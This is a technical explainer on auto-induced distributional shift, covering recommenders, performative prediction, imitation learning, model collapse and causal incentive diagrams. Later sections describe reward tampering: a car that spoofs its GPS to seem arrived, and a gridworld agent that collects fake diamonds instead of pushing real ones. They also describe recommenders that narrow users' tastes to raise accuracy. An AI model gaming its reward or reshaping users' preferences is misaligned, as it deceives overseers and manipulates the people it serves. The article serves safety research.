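# Auto-induced distributional shift: AI systems that change their own inputs

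## What it means for a system to change its own inputs

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a machine learning system's own outputs or actions cause in the data it receives. It can happen whenever those outputs reach the people, machines or files that supply the next inputs. Researchers have studied it in recommendation engines, medical risk scores, robots and, more recently, agents that run on language models.

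A news site might use a recommender, a program that picks the article each visitor sees first, and score it on how accurately it predicts what visitors will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that this score can rise in two ways. The program can get better at predicting, or it can get the same score by making the audience easier to predict, either by narrowing readers' tastes or by driving off the readers whose clicks it keeps getting wrong.

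The engineers presumably meant the first. Krueger and colleagues call the second a form of cheating and classify it as a specification problem, a gap between the metric designers wrote down and what they had in mind. They consider it intractable to specify a penalty for every unwanted method outside toy settings. Learning the missing rules from human feedback is more promising, but it leaves the same gap, because a system can earn better feedback by changing the preferences of the person who gives it.

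### Two ways for the data to change

Here x is what the recommender knows about a visitor, and y is the article that visitor clicks. The input distribution, P(x), is how often each kind of visitor turns up. Most machine learning starts from the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same distribution and no example affects another. This assumption lets an engineer test a model on held-out data and expect similar results in use. It also assumes away the recommender's second route, because it implies that nothing the program shows today can change tomorrow's visitors.

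Distributional shift is any change in the data distribution over time. The joint distribution of visitors x and clicks y factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x), so a shift must change one or both factors.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs. An outlet that runs inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones, and Krueger and colleagues note that this may make a recommender more accurate. Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the distribution of outcomes for a given input, as when the same reader starts clicking on different things. Their example uses the illusory truth effect, a finding from psychology that people who have already seen a false story rate it as more accurate than they otherwise would. Showing the story once may therefore raise a reader's interest in the next one like it.

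Suppose half the visitors are sports fans, whose clicks the recommender predicts correctly 90% of the time, and half are browsers with wide interests, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 75%. If enough browsers leave that they make up only a tenth of the traffic, accuracy rises to 87% through covariate shift, although the recommender predicts no individual visitor any better. If instead everybody stays, but months of sports headlines narrow the browsers' habits until the recommender predicts their clicks correctly 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 85% through concept shift.

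*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes hospital examples of both covariate shift and concept shift. A triage system causes covariate shift when it changes which patients arrive but not the link between symptoms and illness. A readmission model causes concept shift when its warnings trigger follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital, so the same patient features no longer go with the same outcome. Researchers use these terms loosely, and "concept drift" often means any change in the data over time.

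### Policies and the states they visit

For systems that act step by step, such as robots and game players, the usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that grades the result, along with a new state. A policy, π(a given s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

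G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the future rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. An agent gives distant rewards almost full weight when γ is near 1, and is myopic when γ = 0 because it then considers only the immediate reward.

State occupancy is how often a policy visits each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the discounted version as

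d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s at step t, given that it follows π)

where the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. Others drop the discounting and use the plain long-run frequency of visits, as *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) does. The survey works through a machine-replacement problem in which the machine is either good or worn. Starting from a good machine, the optimal policy spends about 69% of its discounted visits in the good state and 31% in the worn one. Without discounting the split is 67 to 33, because discounting gives extra weight to the starting state. An owner who never replaced the machine would push the worn share toward 100%, assuming that worn machines do not mend themselves. The machine wears in the same way for both owners, and only the policy differs.

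An acting system's input distribution depends on its policy, so changing the policy changes the inputs even if nothing else in the world changes. This is usually intended, as when a walking robot is supposed to learn to stay out of states where it is lying on the floor. Krueger and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning normally encourages auto-induced shift, whereas ordinary prediction assumes i.i.d. data, which rules out the shift in theory but often not in practice.

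Wibowo and colleagues would not call the robot's new states a distributional shift. They reserve the term for changes in something that generates the data, such as the physics, the sensors or the reward, and they class the new visits that follow an ordinary policy update as an effect rather than a shift. This narrower usage has an advantage, because a learner that improves will always reach unfamiliar states, and calling every such case a shift could hide the cases where the world itself changed. But anyone who monitors inputs faces unfamiliar states either way, so for that purpose the wider usage of Krueger and colleagues, which classifies shifts by their cause, is more useful.

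### Telling auto-induced shift from external shift

External shift is a change in the inputs that would have happened without the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. Fybish and Susnjak give an ageing population as a hospital example. They call such shifts exogenous and shifts caused by the model endogenous.

Whether a system has changed its own inputs depends on what those inputs would have been without it, which is hard to determine. If a hospital's patients grow older while its triage software redirects them, its records don't show how much of the change in the data comes from each cause. A cluster-randomised trial can provide a comparison by giving the model to some randomly chosen hospitals or wards and not to others. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic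 models*, recommend such trials for evaluating medical models, but acknowledge that they are expensive, take years and are sometimes unethical.

Auto-induced shift can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues also give the example of a collision alarm. If the alarm works, drivers brake and avoid the crashes it predicted. This is a good outcome, but the alarm has changed its own data, and its predictions now look wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same effect in a model that predicts septic shock. Doctors respond to the warning with fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The researchers call such a model a victim of its own success and warn that the models behind the most effective treatment may end up with the lowest measured accuracy.

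*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified case with one yes-or-no patient feature. If a model's predicted probabilities match the actual outcomes both before and after doctors start using it for treatment decisions, the model was useless for those decisions, because it changed nothing in the data. So a tool of this kind can do good only if it causes some auto-induced shift.

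Krueger and colleagues separate good cases from bad by whether the change serves the goal. The alarm is meant to reduce crashes, but a recommender meant to predict the interests its users already have is not meant to make its readership more predictable. The criterion is sensible, but it depends on somebody having a goal in mind beyond the metric, since the metric improved for the recommender and got worse for the alarm.

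The pneumonia case shows a harmful shift that was narrowly avoided. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. An abstract from AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that asthmatics probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor earlier.

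The records contained no auto-induced shift, because doctors had produced the pattern and no model had yet influenced anyone. Deploying the model would have caused the shift. A hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that kept them alive, and asthma would have changed from a sign of low risk of death to a sign of high risk. This would have been concept shift caused by the model's own predictions, and some patients would have died as a result. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret, and the team reasoned that if the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. It chose logistic regression, a simpler method, for use on patients. Logistic regression had learned the same mistake, but a person could find the asthma weight and correct it.

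### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than the name, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. The work that produced the name began with *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj, Shane Legg and Jan Leike, which Krueger presented in May 2019 at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They argued that a training set-up in which one learning process tunes another can give a learner a hidden incentive to shift its own data. The notice for a University of Cambridge talk on the paper (2019) gave the example of a program that has to predict when somebody wants coffee, learns that they drink it on waking, and starts to wake them up.

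The 2019 abstract uses only the term "distributional shift". The 2020 paper introduced and defined the term "auto-induced", and tested in small simulated environments which training methods lead learners to exploit such shifts. The term has since been used with a slightly different meaning. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of research on making AI systems follow human intentions, describes auto-induced shift as the case where a system alters the data "in pursuit of reward". The survey discusses it alongside goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new distribution that it did not create. The original definition of auto-induced shift does not require the pursuit of reward. The 2020 paper separates the shift from the incentive because a system can shift its inputs by accident, with no reward for doing so.

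Other fields study the same phenomenon under other names. Performative prediction, surveyed in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), studies predictive models whose deployment changes the data they have to predict. In robotics, *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses "endogenous distribution shift" for the shift that occurs when an engineer changes a robot's controller and the agents around it move differently in response. In *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (2026), Darbari, Salavati and colleagues describe "endogenous drift" in networks of AI agents that update their own document stores, tools and models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers distributional shift especially difficult for agents because their actions can change the environment.

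### Watching the inputs

A common defence against unfamiliar inputs is an anomaly detector, a program that scores how much each input differs from a reference set of normal ones and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold causes more false alarms, and even a 1% false-alarm rate means about ten a day on a system that takes a thousand steps daily. A high threshold makes the detector miss real changes or catch them late. The number of steps between the start of a change and the first alarm is called the detection delay. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC can be used with any score that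 ranks cases. On one of the pneumonia data sets, the neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, which are the chances that a patient who died had received a higher risk score than one who survived.

AUROC doesn't measure how early a detector raises an alarm. A detector can have an excellent AUROC because it scores the end of a gradual shift far above normal operation, yet raise its first alarm when the shift is nearly over. When a system influences its own data, AUROC can also rise while outcomes get worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours respond best to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's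 AUROC.

When an external shift such as snowfall makes camera images stop resembling summer ones, the detector's score jumps. An auto-induced change can be gradual, with each step close to the last, and it can also affect outcomes without changing the inputs. Had a hospital acted on the pneumonia model, its asthmatic patients would have looked just like those before them, and the first sign of trouble would have been the deaths. Timing matters most when a system can reach states from which no available action leads back to safety. If the system's own behaviour is carrying it toward such a state, an alarm on its inputs may not go off while there is still time to act.

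## Shift without an incentive: retraining loops and compounding errors

A system can change its own inputs even when its training doesn't reward doing so. A bank's credit model does this when it sets interest rates that borrowers then struggle to pay, and a robot trained to imitate a teacher does it when it drifts off the teacher's path. In both cases, a few measurable quantities determine whether the shift dies out or grows.

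### Deploying and retraining

A bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces the concept with this example. When the bank notices that its data have drifted, it will probably retrain on the latest batch, which is the usual response to drift. The new model sets new rates, which change the data again.

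To analyse this loop, Perdomo and colleagues introduce the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results when the bank deploys a model with parameters θ. The map can describe covariate shift, concept shift or both. Ordinary machine learning is the special case where D(θ) is the same for every θ. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

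where the loss is a number that grades each prediction, lower being better. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. The rule scores every candidate on data that the old model produced, so a candidate earns nothing for the data it would bring about itself. (Searching for the model with the lowest loss on its own resulting data, known as performative optimality, would reward such changes.) A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model just returns the same model.

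Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a new drink with a single number θ, in thousands of bottles, and gives the drink more shelf space when the forecast is higher. Average sales are 1 + 0.5θ, so raising the forecast by 1,000 bottles sells another 500. Under squared loss, the best single forecast is the average of the data, so each retraining sets θ to average sales under the previous forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0, the shop sells 1 on average and forecasts 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The forecast is then right on average, but sales have also doubled, even though each retraining only fit the forecast to past sales.

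If the slope is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep climbing until the shop runs out of shelf space. The equation θ = 1 + 1.2θ has a solution at θ = −5, but retraining from any other starting point moves the forecast further away from it. So retraining may not reach a stable model even when one exists.

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a forecast can still be correct after it is published. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which shares its main title with the original paper, begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who held in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that if outcomes stay within a fixed range and respond continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast comes true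 after publication. They did not need to explain how a forecaster would find it by trial and error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets there if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in θ. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward, and the smoothness β is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. For the shop's squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1, and a slope of 0.5 meets the condition while a slope of 1.2 does not.

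To see why, suppose two models have parameters a distance of 1 apart, and each goes through one round of retraining.

1. Deploying them produces two data distributions that are at most ε apart.
2. That difference in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. At the point where the first distribution's loss is flat, the second distribution's loss therefore has a slope of at most βε.
3. A loss that curves at a rate of at least γ can have so small a slope only within βε/γ of its own minimum, so the two retrained models are at most εβ/γ apart.

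If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and all starting points lead to the same stable model. The shop's ratio is 0.5, so the distance between its forecast and the stable one halves each round, from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does. A loss that is linear in θ has no curvature, so its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range. In their example, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model affects the data. Retraining can also fail when the data change abruptly with the model's predictions, which is common. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's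 public schools that actual graduation rates jump at that cut-off. In a simplified version, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts a half or less, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo get around this with no-regret learning algorithms, whose average loss over time comes to match or beat that of the best single model chosen in hindsight on the same data. They prove that if an institution picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable for any distribution map, and the approximation improves with more rounds. In the toy example, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest is enough. The predictions then go 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, and approach 1/2.

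Mixtures matter because a single stable model can be very hard to find even when one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the ratio εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating) in a general game. Researchers doubt that this can be done efficiently.

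Stability, though, means only that retraining no longer changes the model. The world may have changed a great deal by then, as the shop's sales did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never contradict the model.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports no study that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Each deployment reveals D(θ) for only one θ, borrowers may take years to react, and deliberately deploying a bad model to observe the reaction could be unethical. Most experiments therefore add an invented reaction to a real data set. The convergence theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have. For other losses, the survey reports weaker guarantees that training approaches points where the slope of the loss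 is small on the data that results from deploying the model.

The standard set-up also assumes that people finish reacting before the next retraining. The survey describes a variant where only part of the population responds each round while the rest stay as they were. If half of the shop's customers respond each time, the forecasts after the first go 1, 1.25, 1.44, and still approach 2. The gap to 2 shrinks by a quarter per round instead of a half, so the same total shift happens in smaller steps.

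A model's operator may also learn less from data the model has changed. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a German job centre that uses predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. If the training works, the people with the worst predictions find jobs, and the centre's records no longer show what would have happened to them without it. The paper derives a limit on how much worse the model can do on new people than on the people it learned from, which loosens as more of the sample reacts to the predictions.

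They illustrate it with 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. The resulting limit on the gap was 0.3 in units of logistic loss, where always predicting 50% scores 0.69. Of that 0.3, 0.01 came from the limited sample size and 0.29 from the 3% who changed. They then simulated giving training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and the guarantee weakened as the share grew. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, but it applies to what the centre can guarantee, and the actual predictions might hold up better than the worst case. They advise keeping the first model, which nobody had yet reacted to, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react.

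### Acting on one's own errors

A system can also change its inputs within a single run, without retraining. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. A good human driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the demonstrations contain hardly any views from the edge of the road. The cloned driver makes a small steering error, sees a view missing from its training data, steers worse, and drifts further. This is covariate shift, since only the views have changed, and it happens even though training rewarded only matching the expert.

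*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that over T steps, the clone's total cost can exceed the expert's by an amount on the order of εT², where ε here is the chance that the clone errs at each step on states the expert visits, and a step costs at most 1. The excess can grow with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain.

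With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a system whose mistakes did not affect its inputs would average one mistake per run. The quadratic bound gives 100, which is every step, so it rules nothing out here. If no mistake is ever recoverable, the chance that the clone is already off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which reaches 63% by the end of the run. Summing this over all hundred steps gives about 37 bad steps. Some tasks allow lucky recoveries, which lower the total. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for a program that predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output, and the same numbers give about 29 mistakes. Either way, a system that was 99% accurate in testing gets roughly a third of the run wrong.

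Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program first trains on the expert's demonstrations of the task. Then the program performs the task itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The program retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. When the cloned driver drifts toward the verge, the next round of training therefore includes the view from the verge and the steering that corrects the drift. Early versions of the program can reach states that a better version never would, so the expert may take some of the actions in the first rounds.

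This changes the guarantee from εT² to roughly uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the collected states, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1 and the error rate is still 0.01, the guarantee for a hundred steps is about 1 plus the constant. The error rate may well be higher than before, because the program now has to handle the road's edge as well as its middle.

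The quantity u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. On a wide road an expert can correct a swerve within seconds, so u is small. On a cliff road the same swerve may ruin the rest of the trip, so u is on the order of T and the quadratic growth returns. Expert labels for the states after a fall don't help, because the car can't recover from them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable.

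Ross and colleagues point out that retraining on the whole pool of data amounts to follow-the-leader, a no-regret algorithm. Farina and Perdomo later used the same no-regret property for mixtures of predictive models. In both cases the learner keeps the old data instead of fitting only the latest batch.

Compounding errors are a harder problem for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. With discrete actions, such as moves on a chessboard, the errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions they can grow exponentially. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is about 14,000 times larger after a hundred steps. The result holds even for stable systems, where disturbances fade on their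 own, and it applies to any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from the expert's data.

Their proof considers two possible worlds. The demonstrations are too few to show which one the learner is in, and the corrections that keep one stable make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none at all caused larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller ones by the end. These are constructed worst cases, and Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning works if the expert's data are spread out enough.

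*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two fixes that roboticists already use. In action chunking, the robot carries out a short sequence of actions without looking at its new state. If the system is stable on its own, small errors grow because the robot reacts to them, and each chunk gives them time to fade. If the system isn't stable on its own, chunking is not enough. The experimenters then add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations include small deviations and the expert's recoveries from them.

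Unlike DAgger, adding noise doesn't require querying the expert repeatedly. On a simulated running robot it did about as well as the iterative methods, and on a simulated humanoid DAgger could do worse, partly because the states a poor early policy reaches are not very informative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated interaction with the expert. Their theory assumes that the expert can recover from small pushes, so it doesn't help on the cliff road either.

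### Training on one's own output

In DAgger, an expert provides the correct action for each situation the learner encounters. When a generative model trains on text or images that earlier models produced, the training targets also come from a model, and no one outside the loop corrects them.

A model that only estimates an average is enough to show how errors compound. It starts with the average of 100 real measurements. In each round, it generates 100 new measurements scattered around its current average, discards the old ones, and takes the average of the new ones as its next estimate. Each round adds a new sampling error to the earlier ones, and after 100 rounds the typical error is ten times what it was after the first. If the model also estimates the variance by averaging the squared distances from the mean, its estimate is 1% too low per round on average. After 100 rounds, only about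 37% of the variance is left, and rare values are the first to disappear.

If we now keep every batch and average the whole pool, the batch added in round k makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its error is weighted by 1/k. The squared errors then add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error therefore stays below 1.3 times its first value, however many rounds follow.

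In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported the first of these patterns in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called the effect model collapse, and the press took it as a forecast for an internet full of machine-written text.

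Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that the experiment had discarded the original data at every generation. They reproduced the decline when they did the same, but it stopped when they added each generation's output to the original data instead. They found this in language models, image generators and models of molecules. They also derived the same limit of π²/6 in a simplified regression problem.

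Researchers then debated what counts as collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed for regression problems that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This failure is much milder than a model that can only talk about rabbits, but it matters to anyone paying for more data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions in the literature, some conflicting, and argued that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers deleting their real data.

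The reply seems right that keeping the original data prevents runaway degradation, but it is less clear how much a growing share of synthetic data slows improvement. Developers also tend to filter synthetic text before training on it, for example by keeping only answers that a program or a person has checked. The checker then has the same role as the expert in DAgger, so the model no longer learns only from its own output.

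## When an objective rewards changing the inputs

Retraining doubled the shop's sales, although it never scored a forecast on the sales that the forecast would cause. Some objectives do count that effect. A system has an incentive to shift its inputs if it could score better by changing them. This incentive depends only on the objective and on how the world responds, so an engineer can look for it before training. Whether a learner would act on it also depends on the training method.

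### Two ways to lower the loss

Perdomo and colleagues define a model's performative risk, PR(θ), as its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. Changing the parameters θ affects this average twice, because it changes both the loss on each outcome and the probability of each outcome. The product rule therefore gives a gradient with two terms:

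∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ log p_θ(z)]

Here z is a data point from D(θ), ℓ is the loss, p_θ(z) is the probability of z after deployment, and ∇ is the rate of change as θ rises. The first term, the fit term, holds the data fixed and measures how the loss on them changes with the model. The second, the data term, holds the loss on each data point fixed and measures how the expected loss changes as the mix of data points changes. Its factor ∇ log p_θ(z) is positive for data points that become more likely and negative for those that become less likely, so the term is negative when high-loss data points become rarer.

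Ordinary retraining follows only the fit term. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step on the latest data instead of refitting the whole model, also follows only the fit term and so can find only the stable model.

Suppose that a fuller shelf also makes the shop's sales steadier. Average sales are still 1 + 0.5θ, and their variance is now 4 − 0.5θ. The expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and average sales, plus the variance:

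PR(θ) = (1 − 0.5θ)² + 4 − 0.5θ

The fit term works out as θ − 2 and the data term as 0.5 − 0.5θ.

| Forecast θ | Average sales | Variance | Expected squared error | Fit term | Data term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5.00 | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | +2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

Retraining settles at θ = 2, where the forecast is right on average and the fit term is zero. The data term there is −0.5, so a higher forecast would lower the loss further. The two terms cancel at θ = 3, where the loss is lowest even though the forecast is 500 bottles too high on average. That bias adds 0.25 to the error, but the higher forecast lowers the variance by 0.5. If the shop retrained from there, the forecast would fall to 2.5, then 2.25, and continue toward 2, so the optimal model isn't stable under retraining.

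With yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user clicks on an article, the incentive needs no special assumption about variance, because an event is easier to predict the closer its probability is to 0 or 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.3 + 0.5q when the forecast is q. Retraining settles at q = 0.6, which matches the true chance and has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of q = 1 raises the true chance to 0.8 and lowers the error to 0.20. The loss can fall whether the probability moves toward 0 or toward 1, so a model that predicts whether pupils will graduate could lower its loss by making failures more certain.

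To follow the data term on purpose, an operator needs to know how the data respond to the model. Fybish and Susnjak report that performative gradient descent, which estimates this response from past deployments, often outperforms methods that only seek a stable model. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) assumes that the operator knows what family of distributions the data come from, but has to learn along the way how its parameters depend on the model. Derivative-free methods don't model this response. They vary the deployed model and move toward whatever gives a lower measured loss. An operator can do this without meaning to influence anybody, because deploying several models and keeping the one with the best live results selects on the sum of both terms.

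The possible gain from changing the inputs depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. If the loss is strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where ε and γ are the sensitivity and convexity from the retraining condition. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that without those assumptions, the two models may be far apart even for simple distribution maps.

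### Credit for later states

In reinforcement learning, the value of taking action a in state s splits in a similar way:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

The first part is the immediate reward. In the second, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the discounted return the agent can expect from there. The next state is also the agent's next input, so the second part credits the agent for changing its inputs. Setting γ to 0 removes the second part.

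Suppose a recommender can keep showing a reader articles from their usual mix, which they click 60% of the time. It can instead start with a sensational article, which they click only 50% of the time but which narrows their tastes, so that they click 80% of the time on every later visit. With a discount factor of γ = 0, the usual article yields more expected discounted clicks, 0.6 compared with 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the sensational article yields more, 7.7 compared with 6.0. The sensational article is the better choice whenever γ is above 1/3, although the reader and the reward for a click are the same for every γ.

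### Reading incentives off a diagram

The probabilities these calculations need are often unknown, but drawing a causal influence diagram requires knowing only what affects what. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the utility the agent maximises, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means causal influence, while an arrow into a square means that when the agent decides, it knows the variable the arrow comes from.

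*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents a distributional shift as an intervention that replaces the distribution of some variable in the diagram. In its example, a weather-reporting AI used to temperatures averaging 10°C starts getting reports from hotter countries, where the average is 20°C. This representation suits shifts that come from outside the system. Auto-induced shift needs no intervention, because the diagram's arrows already show how the system's own decision affects its inputs.

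Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X if controlling X is a means of gaining utility. The incentive exists when, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X responded as if the agent had made some other decision while everything else responded to the actual one. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to the utility. Without the path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so expected utility would stay the same. For any diagram with the path, they show how to choose the numbers so that the incentive exists.

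A path is therefore necessary for the incentive but not sufficient. If the variance of the shop's sales stayed at 4 regardless of the forecast, the diagram would still have a path from the forecast through sales to the error. But the data term would then be zero at θ = 2, so retraining would settle on the optimal forecast. Within any one round of retraining, the path is missing because the sales used to score the new forecast have already happened.

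In their diagram of a recommender, the system builds a model of the user's original opinions and chooses posts. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine the clicks. The recommender may therefore gain by changing opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir up emotions and make clicks easier to predict. It would also benefit from different original opinions, but no arrow leads from its decision to them, so it has no control incentive on them.

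Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Changes in users' opinions then no longer affect the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, so they propose training it on clicks on posts that users see one at a time. Ordinary browsing data would already include the effect of earlier posts. The redesign removes the incentive to change opinions, but opinions may still change as a side effect.

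The method can't compare the strength of incentives, and it requires knowing the causal structure first. For recommenders, people often disagree about whether posts change opinions. But drawing an arrow from posts to opinions is the cautious choice, and an engineer who can remove that path by design doesn't need to settle the question.

### Tampering with the inputs to a reward

An agent can also have an incentive to change the inputs of its reward function, the program that turns its observations into a score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can change those observations by doing the task or by changing how the world appears in them. They describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

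They also describe a small grid on which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent observes four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds its latest observation shows in the goal area. One tile on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fakes and then going to look at the goal area, without pushing any diamonds. In the diagram, a path runs from the action to the relationship between world and observation, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

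If the agent navigates with the same camera that the reward function uses, fake diamonds hide things it needs to see, which weakens its incentive to fake them. With separate cameras, it can fool the reward function's camera without blocking its own view.

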